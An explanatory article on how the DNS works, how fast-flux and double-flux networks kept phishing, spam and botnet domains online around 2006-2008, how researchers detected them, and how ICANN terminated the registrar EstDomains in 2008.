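# Fast-flux networks and bulletproof domain registrars

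## How a domain name keeps a service reachable, and who can switch it off

Operators of phishing sites, malware and criminal shops use fast-flux networks and bulletproof domain registrars to keep their services online when others try to shut them down. Both exploit the Domain Name System (DNS), the distributed directory that turns a name such as example.com into the numeric IP address of a server. A fast-flux network rapidly rotates the IP addresses behind one domain name, usually among hijacked computers, so that losing any one computer has little effect. A bulletproof registrar sells domain names and ignores complaints about them, so that the name keeps working.

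On the early internet, the Network Information Center kept the names and addresses of all machines in a single file, which it had to redistribute after every change. *RFC 1034* (Mockapetris, 1987), still a basic internet standard, described its replacement, a tree of names in which each organisation runs its own branch. One design goal was that a name should not have to contain a network address. The owner of a name can therefore move a service to another machine, even in another country, without users noticing. Companies do this whenever they change hosting firms, and a criminal who has just lost a server can do it too. At the end of June 2026 there were 401.6 million registered domain names, according to Verisign's *Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026).

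### One lookup, step by step

When someone clicks on a link to www.example.com, the browser passes the name to a resolver, a server that looks names up on users' behalf. An internet provider, an employer or a public service such as Google usually runs it. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it first queries a root server. The root holds only the list of domain endings and their name servers, so it refers the resolver to the name servers for .com. Those belong to the registry, the organisation that keeps the master list of names under one ending. The registry's list shows only which name servers hold the details for example.com, so the resolver queries one of those next. This server, called the authoritative name server, has the domain's official records and returns the IP address. The resolver passes the address to the browser, which connects directly to the web server.

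An authoritative server publishes DNS records, and a resolver fetches them. People often call both "name servers" or "DNS servers", but *DNS Terminology* (2024), a glossary from the internet's main standards body, the IETF, warns about this because the two have different roles.

Three types of record matter most. An A record gives the IP address for a name (an AAAA record does the same for newer, longer addresses). An NS record gives the authoritative name servers for a domain, and resolvers find those servers through the registry's copy of the record. A CNAME record makes one name an alias of another, so the lookup starts again with the second name. Holz, Gorecki and colleagues give an ordinary example in *Measuring and Detecting Fast-Flux Service Networks*. The image server of the magazine PC World was an alias for a name at Akamai, a company that delivers other firms' web content from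 many locations. That name was an alias for a second Akamai name, which led to two IP addresses.

Every record also has a TTL (time to live), the number of seconds for which a resolver may reuse the answer before querying again. The domain's administrator sets this number. Without this caching, every click would require the full series of DNS queries, but caching also means that a change takes time to reach everyone. Afek and Litmanovich (2024), in *Decoupling DNS Update Timing from TTL Values*, treat the TTL as a recovery time. If a shop publishes a wrong address with a TTL of twelve hours, customers whose resolvers have cached it will keep getting that address after the shop corrects the record, some for the full twelve hours. A TTL of two minutes would limit the delay to two minutes.

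Short TTLs also make a service unreachable soon after its name servers fail. In October 2016, an attack by the Mirai botnet disabled name servers at Dyn, a company that ran them for Twitter, Netflix and Reddit, among others. Resolvers discarded their stored answers within minutes, as the TTLs required, and could not get new ones. The attack did not target the companies' web servers, but users could no longer find them.

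Mockapetris expected TTLs of several days for a typical machine, but *XDRI Attacks* (2022) found that 55% of the 100,000 most popular sites had a TTL under five minutes and 14% had one of a minute or less. Most of these sites seldom move. Afek and Litmanovich tracked 200 domains and found that 83% changed address less than once a month on average, so for them a short TTL is a precaution in case they need to move quickly. A short TTL is also poor evidence of bad intent. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), Lim, Mok and colleagues found a median TTL of 3,994 seconds, a little over an hour, among the phishing domains whose records they collected, and only 2.1% had a TTL below one minute.

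### Who sells names, and under what rules

The person or firm that wants a name, the registrant, normally buys it from a registrar, a company that sells names to the public and enters them in the registry. Many registrars work through resellers, often web-hosting or web-design firms, which take the customer's order and money while the registrar keeps the contract with the registry. If a reseller sold the name, an investigator who asks the registrar who bought it may learn only which reseller passed on the order.

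The rules for a domain name depend on its ending. Generic endings (gTLDs) such as .com and .top come under contracts with ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the DNS. To sell them, a registrar needs ICANN's accreditation, which requires it to show financial stability and technical competence. Two-letter country endings (ccTLDs) such as .de and .tk mostly follow local rules. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a phishing registration study coordinated by ICANN staff, notes that a registrar may need only the national registry's approval to sell these names, and that country registries have no contract with ICANN on handling abuse. Country endings accounted for 145.6 million names at the end of 2025, more than a third of the total (Verisign, *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 386.9 Million Domain Name Registrations*, 2026).

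Even for generic endings, the contracts cover a limited list of harms. According to ICANN's *Preliminary Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025), they define "DNS abuse" as malware, botnets, phishing, pharming, and spam that delivers any of the other four. Phishing means tricking people into revealing sensitive information such as passwords or card numbers, typically by luring them to a copy of a real website. Pharming sends users to a false site by tampering with DNS answers. A botnet is a set of compromised machines controlled by one operator, who sends them orders through servers or channels called command and control (C2).

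The list does not cover other wrongdoing on a website. The *Report on an Interoperable Approach to Addressing Abuse Handling in the DNS* (2021), from ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee, states that the contracts do not oblige registrars or registries to monitor or suspend names because of a site's content. The committee gives advice but has no power to enforce it. ICANN also has no authority over hosting companies, which rent out the servers, or over the firms that run resolvers.

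### Five places to cut a service off

A lookup passes through several hands before the visitor reaches a server, and most of them can stop it.

| Who acts | What they do | Who loses access | What the criminal must replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting provider | Removes the pages or disconnects the server | Everyone, until the name points elsewhere | The server and the A record |
| Name server operator | Stops answering for the domain | Everyone, as stored answers expire | The name servers and the NS records |
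| Registrar | Suspends the name | Everyone, as stored answers expire | The name, and every link that contains it |
| Registry | Suspends or redirects the name | Everyone, as stored answers expire | The name, and every link that contains it |
| Resolver operator | Refuses to return the address | Users of that resolver only | Nothing, unless those users matter; then the name |

The technical step takes minutes at any of these points. Most of the delay comes from deciding whether to take it, and hosting providers vary a great deal in how they decide. In *ReDence* (2026), a study of an automated scam detector, researchers reported 4,042 malicious websites to the firms that hosted them and to four browser-protection services. Over seven days the share of sites offline rose from 17.7% to 41.3%, so more than half were still up a week after a well-documented complaint. Some of the sites that went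 offline would have disappeared anyway; 26 providers confirmed that the reports had helped them remove 583, about one in seven of those reported.

The name server operator gets less attention, though the Dyn attack showed how completely a service depends on it. The operator is often also the registrar or the hosting company. A criminal who loses name servers can rent others, but the registrar has to enter them in the registry, so the criminal needs a registrar that will keep accepting instructions.

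A registrar suspends a domain name by setting a status code called clientHold, where "client" means the registrar as the registry's customer. The registry then leaves the domain out of the DNS, so the name stops resolving. ICANN's *EPP Status Codes* describes the code as uncommon and usually used for legal disputes, unpaid bills or pending deletion. Afnic, the registry for .fr, gives the example of a name whose registrar might have had a commercial dispute with the holder. Registrars suspend phishing sites with the same code they use for customers who do not pay.

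It is harder to establish how quickly registrars act. Lim and colleagues followed 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months and found that names stayed on the registry's published list for an average of 11.5 days after a blocklist caught them. The fake sites themselves may have gone offline sooner, since a host can remove a site while its name still resolves. Registrars can be much faster. Nosyk and colleagues cite research on China in which most registrars suspended gambling and adult sites within 24 hours of a report.

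ICANN's committee could not agree on a reasonable time for acting on a complaint. Its report allowed each party 24 hours, called 48 hours from the first report of abuse the optimum, and set an outer limit of 96 hours for complaints that had to pass through several companies. Seven members dissented, objecting that phishing research puts the useful window at a few hours and that many domains that distribute malware or control botnets are active for only a day. The dissenters have the stronger argument on phishing, because a phisher who collects passwords within hours loses little when the domain stops working days later. The regression in *INFERMAL* fits their view. The speed of removal made little difference to where phishers registered domains, and the study suggests this is probably because even a short-lived domain is profitable.

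The registry can do everything the registrar can, and its decision overrides the registrar's. The gTLD Registries Stakeholder Group's *Combatting DNS Abuse* (2021) lists six options: refer the case to the registrar, suspend the name (serverHold), lock it against changes, redirect it, transfer it or delete it. Registries usually choose suspension. Deletion works less well because anyone, including the same criminal, can register the name again once it returns to the market. Redirection moves the name to new name servers, which may be used to show a police notice or to record which infected machines connect, a setup defenders call a sinkhole.

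Registries have been reluctant to act first. They have no contract with the registrant, and the committee's majority thought this exposed them to legal and financial risk. It wanted the registrar to act first and the registry to step in if the registrar refused or did not reply. The same seven members disagreed here too, noting that several registries already suspended hundreds of thousands of names a year between them with no real adverse consequences. Waiting for the registrar also does little good when the registrar itself is enabling the abuse.

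Caution is justified, however, because suspension takes down the whole domain: every page, every subdomain, all the email, and any other domain whose name servers have names inside it. If a criminal registered the name for abuse, nobody else suffers. But Lim and colleagues classed only 66.1% of their phishing domains as malicious registrations. The rest belonged to legitimate owners whose websites attackers had broken into, and suspending one of those names harms the victim of the break-in. Under the committee's scheme, complaints about these domains go to the owner and the hosting provider, who can remove the fake page and leave the rest alone.

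Resolver operators can be the quickest to act, because they can load a blocklist automatically and don't need anyone else's consent. But a blocked site stays reachable for everyone who uses another resolver, and mistakes in the list cut off innocent sites.

### The same site, hit twice

A phisher might register a name resembling a parcel company's, set its TTL to five minutes, and send 100,000 text messages linking to it at 9:00 a.m. If the hosting provider disconnects the server at 11:00 after a complaint, the phisher can change the A record at 11:20 to point to a copy of the pages at another provider. A resolver that stored the old address at 11:19 would keep returning it until 11:24. After that, everyone who tapped the link would reach the new server, except users of the few resolvers that ignore the TTL. The interruption would last as long as the phisher took to notice and react, plus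 at most one TTL. With a twelve-hour TTL, some visitors would be sent to the old address until late that evening. The phisher wouldn't need to change the messages, because they contain the name rather than the address.

At three in the afternoon the registrar suspends the name. The registry drops it from its list, and new lookups return the answer that no such domain exists. But stored addresses last up to five more minutes, and a resolver that has stored the referral to the phisher's name servers may keep using it until that record expires, which can take a day or more. After that, none of the 100,000 links work. The second server is still running, and anyone who typed in its IP address might see the fake page, but no message contains that address. A new name can cost as little as a dollar under some endings, according to Lim and colleagues, but the phisher has to send every message again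 to use it.

Losing a domain name is worse for a botnet operator. The name is written into the malware, and thousands of infected machines look it up to get commands. When it stops resolving, the machines keep looking it up, and the operator cannot send them a replacement because the old name was the way to reach them. The operator loses the botnet unless the malware already had a second place to look for commands.

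## How fast flux and double flux worked, 2006 to 2008

The phisher in the parcel-company example lost twenty minutes because someone had to notice that the server was gone and change the A record. In a fast-flux network, software changes the record every few minutes, whether or not anyone has complained. By the time an internet provider reads a complaint about one machine, the domain name may already point to a different one.

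People who fought spam coined the term "fast flux". Evron (2006), in *Fast-Flux (fast IP changing hosts)*, warned network operators about phishing sites whose DNS record switched to a new address, or to ten new ones, at intervals from ten minutes to a day. Until about a year earlier, Evron had seen little more than trial runs of the technique. Evron also concluded, as most later work did, that defenders had to remove the DNS record, and sometimes the whole domain, because nobody could remove the machines fast enough.

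Later in 2006 William Salusky examined the software on the hijacked machines and described it in the SANS Internet Storm Center's *Phishing by proxy*. He had followed up complaints about phishing sites on home internet connections and found that the customers were innocent, because an 11-kilobyte program had turned their computers into relays. The program notified its operator that it was available, passed web traffic to another server, and could also answer DNS queries as an authoritative name server if the operator wanted. Few antivirus products detected it.

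### One site behind ten home computers

Holz and colleagues took their main example, thearmynext.info, from a spam email of July 2007. They looked the name up and got five IP addresses with a TTL of 600 seconds. Three belonged to home connections in the United States, and the other two to connections in Germany and Portugal. Ten minutes later, when the answer had expired, they looked again and got five addresses, none from the first set.

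Behind each address was a flux agent, a compromised machine that relayed visitors to a server elsewhere. When someone clicked the link, a resolver would return the five addresses and the browser would connect to one of them, say the computer in Portugal. That computer would pass the request to the hidden server, which researchers call the control node or the mothership. The mothership would send the page back through the Portuguese computer, and the visitor would see an ordinary website. An hour later, the same visitor would probably reach it through a different computer. In Dark Reading's *Attackers Hide in Fast Flux* (2007), Ralph Logan of the Honeynet Project, a research group that sets up decoy computers for criminals to infect, described visitors being sent to one home PC for a few minutes and then to another.

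In single flux, the agents rotate but the domain's name servers stay the same. The term comes from the Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* (2007), the first detailed public account. Bitsight's *On the Move*, which describes a much later fast-flux service, still starts from that definition. One example in *Know Your Enemy* is divewithsharks.hk, a site that recruited money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own bank accounts. On 3 February 2007 the domain pointed to five home or business connections. Half an hour later, two of the five had changed. After another half hour, four were new and the fifth had dropped off the list and returned. The two name servers were the same each time.

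According to the Honeynet Project, operators tested their agents, withdrew the ones that did not respond and preferred those with good connections. Because the fake pages sat on one mothership, operators had much less to maintain than a phisher who copied them to a hundred hacked servers. An investigator who got access to an agent usually found no fake pages and few logs on it. Since an agent passes on whatever it receives, one criminal could run the agents and let others use them for pharmacies, phishing or malware.

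### What five unreliable machines add up to

Home computers make poor servers because their owners switch them off. Suppose each agent is online 70% of the time and a domain name points to five of them. If they fail independently, all five are offline at once with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.00243, so at least one is online 99.8% of the time. The site would be unreachable for about 25 minutes a week, compared with about 50 hours if it were on a single agent.

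The real figure would be somewhat different, because the calculation assumes that a browser tries the next address when the first fails, and Holz and colleagues note that basic clients use only the first. It also assumes that computers go offline independently, whereas those in one country tend to go off at the same time of night. Operators could offset this by spreading agents over many time zones, which is how Konte, Feamster and Jung, in *Fast Flux Service Networks* (2008), explain the agents they found in 50 countries. The calculation also leaves out the operators' practice of replacing dead machines within minutes.

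A visitor can reach the site only if the domain name resolves, an agent answers and the mothership is running, so the chance of reaching it is the product of those three probabilities. If the registrar has suspended the name, that chance is zero, however many agents are available.

The DNS was a weak part of the system even without a suspension. Holz and colleagues looked up 33 fast-flux domains every five minutes for seven weeks, and 16,474 of 374,427 queries failed (4.4%, though their paper gives 4.60%). In comparison, 17 of 128,847 lookups of 16 legitimate domains failed. The researchers attribute the outages mainly to the name servers.

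### Double flux and the registrar

In single flux, the name servers stay fixed, so complaints can target them. To avoid this, an operator can also move the name servers onto compromised machines and rotate them, which is called double flux.

In April 2007 the Honeynet Project recorded an attack of this kind on users of MySpace, then a leading social network. The fake login page was at login.mylspacee.com. At 18:47 that name pointed to five home connections, and the domain's five name servers were on five other home connections. Four minutes later all five of the site's addresses had changed, but the name servers' addresses had not. By 21:13 all five name servers had also moved to different machines at new addresses, though they kept their names, ns1 to ns5 under a .hk domain.

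Rotating name servers is harder than rotating a website's IP addresses. A domain's owner can change its A record without involving anyone else, but resolvers find its name servers through records in the parent zone, which the registry maintains. The registry may also have to publish the name servers' IP addresses, because a resolver can't get the address of ns1.example.com from that server without already knowing it. As Konte and colleagues point out, changing either of these requires an update to the parent zone, which the operator has to request through the registrar.

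An ordinary owner changes name servers when changing DNS provider, perhaps once in several years. The Honeynet Project notes that double flux works only if the registrar allows frequent changes, which normal management of a domain seldom requires. A registrar that reviewed these requests would soon wonder why a customer kept moving name servers from one household's broadband connection to another's. But a registrar did not have to be corrupt to be useful to the operator, as long as it accepted changes automatically. Double flux frees the operator from relying on a name-server company but increases the operator's reliance on the registrar.

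The technique was common in the spam that Konte and colleagues studied. They took domains from spam sent to a large trap between October and December 2007, looked each one up every five minutes in early 2008, and recorded the answers at every level of the DNS from the root down. They kept 384 domains that changed at least one record and could be assigned to one of 21 sales campaigns, which together accounted for 115,198 emails. About four-fifths of these domains changed both their web addresses and their name servers. The largest campaign, an online pharmacy with 149 domains, used double flux for 52% of them. For the other 48%, it changed the names of the name servers as well as the addresses.

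One of the pharmacy's domains, pathsouth.com, pointed to fifteen IP addresses and had four name servers. Six minutes later, most of the IP addresses and one of the name servers had changed. One computer was then serving as both a name server and a web relay. The name-server records had a TTL of two days, so some resolvers would have kept querying the replaced name server. This probably did the pharmacy little harm, because three other name servers remained and, as Konte and colleagues observe, people visit a scam site only a few times.

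Registration checks on 7 May 2008 found 271 of the 384 domains still active, at least four months after the spam that advertised them. Three Chinese registrars had 257 of the 271. These figures cover only the surviving domains, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that criminals had picked out a few registrars. If other registrars had suspended their share of the missing 113 domains, the original spread was wider, and the figures would reflect which registrars left such domains alone more than which ones criminals preferred. More than 90% of the domains ended in .com, and two of the three registrars were accredited by ICANN.

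### Telling a criminal network from Akamai

Companies such as Akamai also point one domain name to many machines and change the addresses often, to send each visitor to a nearby server and to route around failures. Among the 500 most popular websites of 2007, Holz and colleagues found that almost 33% returned more than one address and about 43% had a TTL of 30 minutes or less. The Akamai addresses behind PC World's images had a TTL of 20 seconds, compared with 600 seconds for the spammer's domain, thearmynext.info, so any rule against short TTLs that blocked the spammer would also have blocked the magazine's images.

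The two do differ in which machines they can use. A delivery company chooses where to put its servers and usually answers a given user with a few that stand close together. A criminal has to take whatever computers the malware has infected, which belong to customers of many internet providers. Holz and colleagues therefore counted the networks behind a name as well as the addresses. By a network they meant an autonomous system, a part of the internet that one organisation runs, such as an internet provider. They looked each name up twice, waiting for the TTL to expire in between, and calculated

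flux-score = 1.32 × (number of different addresses) + 18.54 × (number of different networks).

"Measuring and Detecting Fast-Flux Service Networks" (2008) classed a domain name as fast flux if its score was above 142.38. Each additional network hosting the domain's IP addresses raised the score about as much as fourteen additional addresses.

The two lookups of thearmynext.info returned ten addresses, which add 13.2 to its score. Each network adds 18.54, so the addresses must lie in at least seven networks for the score to exceed the threshold of 142.38. Seven networks bring it to 142.98, but with only six it would be 124.44 and the name would pass as legitimate. The first five addresses lay in four networks, so the second five had to add at least three more. MySpace's real site returned the same three neighbouring addresses each time, which score 22.5 if they are in a single network.

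They set the weights using 128 domains that they had confirmed as fast flux and 5,803 legitimate ones, with a standard method that finds the line separating two groups by the widest margin. In repeated tests on domains left out of the calculation, the score was right 99.98% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a rule that called every domain legitimate. That is about one error in the whole collection. But the test had fewer hard cases than its size suggests, because many of the legitimate domains came from a general web directory, and few small sites are spread over many networks.

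Holz and colleagues also considered the number of name servers, but their score gives it a weight of zero, so the score cannot distinguish single from double flux. They expected operators to try to evade the score, for example by sorting their agents and returning addresses from one part of the internet at a time. An operator could do this only with enough machines online in each place, and a botnet's owner doesn't control when the machines are on.

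Over repeated lookups, a content delivery company eventually starts to repeat its addresses, while a fast-flux domain keeps returning new ones. Konte and colleagues counted blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses over several weeks. No popular site used more than 12 blocks when they queried it from one place, but about 40% of fast-flux domains used at least 300. The fast-flux domains' TTLs were only slightly shorter than those of the popular sites. Defenders could therefore recognise fast flux from DNS responses, but it was much harder to write a rule against the technique without catching legitimate companies. ICANN opened an inquiry in 2008 but never banned the technique.

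### How common it was

Holz and colleagues found 7,389 domains in 22,264 spam emails from August 2007. The score flagged 2,197 of those domains, or 29.7%, as fast-flux, and this figure drew the most attention. Researchers who studied spam from November 2006 had reported no fast-flux networks, although some of the scams they found hosted on several IP addresses may have used fast flux.

The 30% figure counts full names, and many spammers put different meaningless words in front of the same registered domain. Without those prefixes, the 2,197 names shrink to 563 domains, of which 291 ended in .com and 245 in .cn. Holz and colleagues don't say how far the other 5,192 names would shrink, so the share of registered domains could have been well below 30% or above it.

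The same group monitored 33 domains for seven weeks and found 18,214 addresses in 818 networks. Home providers reassign addresses, so one machine could be counted more than once, but the researchers argued that this inflated the count only a little because an operator would pick computers that stayed online. They also sent test requests through 300 agents. All 300 identified themselves in the same way, and behind them were only three kinds of server, one of which answered 275 times. Thousands of relays apparently led to a few motherships. Until late March 2007, the Honeynet Project had likewise known of only two main motherships, which served many thousands of domains.

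Storm, a botnet that spread through spam, was the largest user of fast flux. Dark Reading reported in July 2007 that the groups behind Storm and Warezov, another malware family, had each moved to fast flux in the preceding months. Storm's domains offered copies of its malware, so each visitor who installed it added a machine to the botnet. Over four weeks in August 2007, one of these domains, tibeam.com, pointed to more than 50,000 different IP addresses.

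Nazario and Holz (2008), in *As the net churns*, found that fast flux was smaller than figures like this suggested. They followed more than 900 fast-flux domains through the first half of 2008. In CircleID's *Peering into Fast Flux Botnet Activity* (2008), Nazario wrote that a handful of botnets ran the domains and that only a few thousand machines were in use at any one time. The daily count he gave ICANN's working group, about 3,000 addresses, is consistent with that.

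The detailed results of Konte and colleagues fit this view better than their headline number does. Only three of their 21 campaigns, the pharmacy and two sellers of replica watches, used more than a thousand web addresses. The other 18 used 15 or fewer each, and one of these had 50 domains on five addresses. The study included any domain with a single changed record in a month, so roughly half of its 384 domains were on small groups of servers, little like the network behind thearmynext.info. The three large campaigns also shared machines. The pharmacy had used 1,203 of the 1,204 addresses behind one watch seller.

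A botnet with a few thousand active relays can be much larger than that number suggests. Nazario and Holz estimated that DNS queries revealed only about 1% of Storm, because the operator put only a fraction of the infected machines into the DNS at a time. If the estimate is right, removing every visible machine would have left about 99 in reserve for each one removed.

### How much longer the sites lasted

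Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, measured how much this helped phishers. They took reports from between February and April 2007 from PhishTank, a public collection of phishing addresses, and visited each site twice an hour until it disappeared. They separated ordinary phishing sites from those of the Rock Phish group, which accounted for 52.6% of the reports.

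Before it adopted fast flux, Rock Phish bought meaningless domain names such as lof80.info and pointed them to a pool of hijacked machines, which relayed visitors to servers with up to 20 fake bank sites each. Its emails put a bank's name and a changing number in front of the domain, so almost every link was different and filters that looked for repeated links missed them. Moore and Clayton counted 421 of these domains on 125 IP addresses. The group began to test fast flux in February 2007 and used it more widely from March, with five addresses at a time. Its 72 fast-flux domains used 4,287 addresses in the eight weeks. In *Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense*, a set of slides on the same research, Moore took this as a sign of how cheap compromised machines were.

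| Type of phishing site | Number measured | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sites | 1,695 | 62 hours | 20 hours |
| Rock Phish domains without fast flux | 421 | 95 hours | 55 hours |
| Fast-flux domains | 57 | 196 hours | 111 hours |

On average, a fast-flux domain lasted about three times as long as an ordinary phishing site, and the median lifetime was nearly six times as long. The true gap may have been wider, because the study left out many ordinary sites that had disappeared before the first visit. The median fast-flux domain lasted under five days, but some survived for weeks or months. Dark Reading's *Phishing in Fast Flux* had suggested that they might, since registrars were harder to persuade than internet providers.

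Rotating addresses do not explain the whole difference. Many ordinary phishing pages were on hacked websites or free web space, where the host could delete them, but defenders needed a registrar to take down Rock Phish's domains, with or without fast flux. It is therefore fairer to compare Rock Phish's domains with and without fast flux. The median roughly doubled with fast flux, but this rests on 57 domains, mostly or entirely the work of one gang. Moore and Clayton thought that part of the advantage came from confusion, because the names did not resemble a bank's, the agents held no bank pages, and the changing setup made it hard for a registrar or an internet provider to judge what it was looking at.

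From the visitor logs of ordinary phishing sites, Moore and Clayton estimated that a site collected 18 victims if it came down within a day of the first report, and 8 more for each further day. They had no logs for fast-flux sites, but at the same rate, one that lasted eight days would collect about 75 victims, against about 30 for an ordinary site of average lifetime. In *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites* (2009), they and Henry Stern found that fast-flux attacks accounted for 68% of phishing spam, and judged these attacks the greatest phishing threat.

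### The name and the hidden server

Fast flux protected the machines that were easiest to replace. The mothership stayed in one place, and finding it would in principle expose the whole operation. Holz and colleagues suggested that an internet provider with an agent on its network could find the mothership by sending the agent a request and watching where the agent forwarded it. Salusky, in *Excerpt from a chapter in the continuing saga of Fast Flux and SSDD*, advised providers to block a mothership instead of trying to have it disconnected, because it would reappear somewhere else about 20 minutes later. Seizing a mothership was therefore a weak way to keep the sites offline, though it could still yield evidence about the people who ran it.

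The domain name was a more promising target, because it was in emails that the operator could not take back. Rock Phish's behaviour also suggests that names took more effort to replace than machines. Moore and Clayton compared what the gang lost each day with what it added. The correlation was 0.74 for the machines in its original system, as if software replaced each one that disappeared, but only 0.34 for domains. They concluded that people were probably still choosing and buying the names by hand, and that the gang bought new names even while old ones worked, because spam filters learned to block the old ones.

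But suspending one domain did not stop a gang that had dozens. The pharmacy in Konte and colleagues' data had 149, and losing one spoiled only the emails that contained it. Groups of domains often shared name servers, so disabling those servers could take down many domains at once. Rock Phish's original sites all failed together only once during the eight weeks, when all the addresses of its name servers stopped working. Yet Moore and Clayton found no systematic effort to suspend the domains used only to name those servers.

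Nazario and Holz found that most fast-flux domains lay unused for more than 30 days after registration, so someone might have been able to stop them before criminals used them. Nazario proposed that registrars use that time to find and disable names that resembled ones already in use, and he had begun to work with some registrars on removals.

How well this worked depended on how quickly registrars removed the domains, and they got faster with experience. Rock Phish's .hk domains lasted much longer in the first month the gang used them than in later months, and the same happened when it turned to .cn. The number of working Rock Phish domains climbed through March 2007 because one registrar was slow to remove .hk names. Once the people who handled complaints understood the attacks, the gang moved to another top-level domain where staff did not yet recognize them.

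## EstDomains and the first termination of a registrar favoured by criminals, 2008

Rock Phish had to keep changing top-level domains because complaint handlers learned to recognise its names. A registrar that ignored complaints could spare a criminal that trouble. The best-known example in 2008 was EstDomains, a company in Tartu, Estonia, that managed about 281,000 domain names. F-Secure, a Finnish antivirus firm, described it as the largest registrar used by online criminals. ICANN ended its accreditation that November for reasons unrelated to its customers' conduct.

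### What a customer gains when nobody acts on complaints

In SC Magazine's *ICANN cuts ties with Estonia domain registrar*, F-Secure's head of research, Mikko Hypponen, explained that anyone who hosts malicious material needs a domain name, and therefore a registrar willing to ignore complaints about it. The main benefit of such a registrar is time, because the links in emails already sent keep working until it acts.

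A careless registrar also helps its customers stay anonymous. Registrars collect contact details from buyers, and in 2008 anyone could look these up in WHOIS, the public directory of domain owners. If the registrar does not check the details, one buyer can register a hundred names, each under a different invented identity, and an investigator who finds one name cannot use its contact details to find the others. This matters most to gangs that buy in bulk, like the pharmacy with 149 domains in Konte and colleagues' data. Double flux also needs a tolerant registrar, because every change of name servers goes through the registrar.

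Some of the problems with EstDomains were on record before ICANN acted. In *Washington Post to expose ICANN registrar ESTDomains*, a message to an ICANN mailing list, Younger pointed to an online list of Storm botnet fast-flux domains registered through the company. Younger also reported that LegitScript and KnujOn, two groups that tracked illegal pharmacies and spam, had asked EstDomains to shut down an unlicensed steroid shop. They apparently got no reply, and the shop stayed open. EstDomains sold a privacy service that kept customers' details out of WHOIS, but the service had recently failed for more than three weeks, exposing all of those details.

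F-Secure probably first came across EstDomains in 2005, when the main site spreading malware through a flaw in Windows image files was found to be using a domain registered there. By 2008 F-Secure had counted tens of thousands of malicious domains registered through the company, including domains used for command-and-control servers, sites that infected visitors and shops selling fake antivirus software. This total covers three years, so it doesn't show what share of the 281,000 names were malicious at any one time. F-Secure described the share only as "a big part" and noted that some customers were legitimate.

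EstDomains denied any wrongdoing, and in September 2008 it said it had suspended more than 5,000 domains for malware in a single week. If so, it had removed nearly 2% of its names, which suggests that it could act quickly when it wanted to. Hines (2008), in *Registrars Take Heed of Researchers*, did not think the timing was a coincidence. About a week earlier Directi, a large Indian registrar, had said it was cutting ties with EstDomains after KnujOn and another group, HostExploit, criticised the relationship. Garth Bruen of KnujOn doubted the promise of reform because EstDomains still called itself a US company, though its only presence there was a registration in Delaware.

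### From the conviction to the termination

On 6 February 2008 an Estonian court convicted EstDomains' president, Vladimir Tsastsin, of credit card fraud, money laundering and document forgery. *There's No Going it Alone*, Garris's case study of the later investigation, describes a scheme in which fictitious refunds were credited to payment cards and the money was withdrawn from cash machines. Garris gives the sentence as the time Tsastsin had already spent in custody, F-Secure as six months, and Softpedia (2008) as three years.

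ICANN did nothing about the conviction for more than eight months. On 8 September the journalist Brian Krebs reported it in his *Washington Post* column, and people in the ICANN community then began looking for the court records, according to security blogger garwarner's *Ding Dong The Witch Is Dead! (ICANN Pulls the Plug on ESTDomains)* (2008). On 28 October Stacy Burnette, ICANN's director of contractual compliance, notified Tsastsin in writing that the accreditation would end on 12 November.

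EstDomains replied the next day. It argued that Tsastsin's conviction was under appeal and that Konstantin Poltev had replaced him as president in June. ICANN suspended the termination while it checked these claims.

On 7 November Burnette lifted the stay and set a new termination date of 24 November. ICANN's *Notice of Termination (Termination Stay Lifted)* (2008) gives no reasons except that ICANN had investigated, but it shows that EstDomains had tried to replace Tsastsin as its official contact. ICANN rejected the change because EstDomains had sent notice of it to ICANN's Brussels office instead of its California headquarters, so Tsastsin remained the primary contact in ICANN's records. The accreditation ended on the new date, 27 days after the first notice.

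### Why ICANN relied on a fraud conviction

ICANN acted under section 5.3 of its Registrar Accreditation Agreement, the contract every gTLD registrar signs. As quoted by ICANN (2008), the section allowed termination if a court convicted an officer or director of a felony, or of a lesser offence related to financial activities, and the company did not remove that person. EstDomains disputed both conditions, since the clause might not apply if the conviction was not final or if Tsastsin had left. But by the company's own account, he remained president for about four months after the verdict.

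The clause did not cover phishing or malware, and the agreement did not require registrars to suspend names used for either until ICANN added such a duty in 2024. ICANN did have rules on registrant data, but Computerwoche's *Case reveals ICANN's criteria for terminating a registrar* observed that many registrars were still in business even though their customers ran spam sites with false or incomplete WHOIS details.

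Enforcing those rules was also slower. ICANN first had to send a notice of breach and let the registrar fix the problem, and the registrar could contest a termination in arbitration. A registrar accused of keeping false data might correct the records in the complaint and carry on. ICANN sent another registrar, Desto, a breach notice on 30 March 2009, and the termination took effect almost seven months later, on 23 October, according to ICANN's *Notice of Termination of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2009). Some of that delay may have been ICANN's own.

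Krebs and the researchers probably looked into EstDomains because of the abuse, since they were investigating its customers when its president's conviction came to light. But it was the conviction that allowed ICANN to remove EstDomains quickly. If the president had had a clean record, ICANN would have had a much weaker case, even with the same customers. The termination was therefore of little use as a precedent against other registrars that ignored complaints.

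### Where the 281,000 names went

When a registrar loses its accreditation, its customers have nobody to renew their domain names or update their records. ICANN's board had adopted the *De-Accredited Registrar Transition Procedure* (2008) on 1 October to protect these customers. ICANN staff had already used a version of it for four other registrars.

ICANN first works with the registries to make sure no names are deleted by accident. It then gives the outgoing registrar about a week to nominate a successor, and checks whether the nominee is in good standing, has experience with the domain endings involved, and has ties to the outgoing registrar that would let the old company keep control. If the outgoing registrar will not cooperate, or ICANN rejects its choice, ICANN invites other registrars to apply. Customer records come from the old registrar or from the backup copy that registrars deposit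 in escrow in case they fail. By September 2008, 792 registrars with nearly 95% of gTLD names had enrolled in the escrow programme.

ICANN's ten criteria for choosing among applicants include customer service, experience with a similar number of names, and how much the applicant will pay for them. None requires the new registrar to look for abusive names. ICANN could tell registries to delete names, but only in unusual cases, such as when they all appeared to be test registrations without a real owner. Transferring names instead of deleting them is sensible when a registrar goes bankrupt and its customers have done nothing wrong, but at EstDomains it gave the operators of malware sites the same protection as everyone else.

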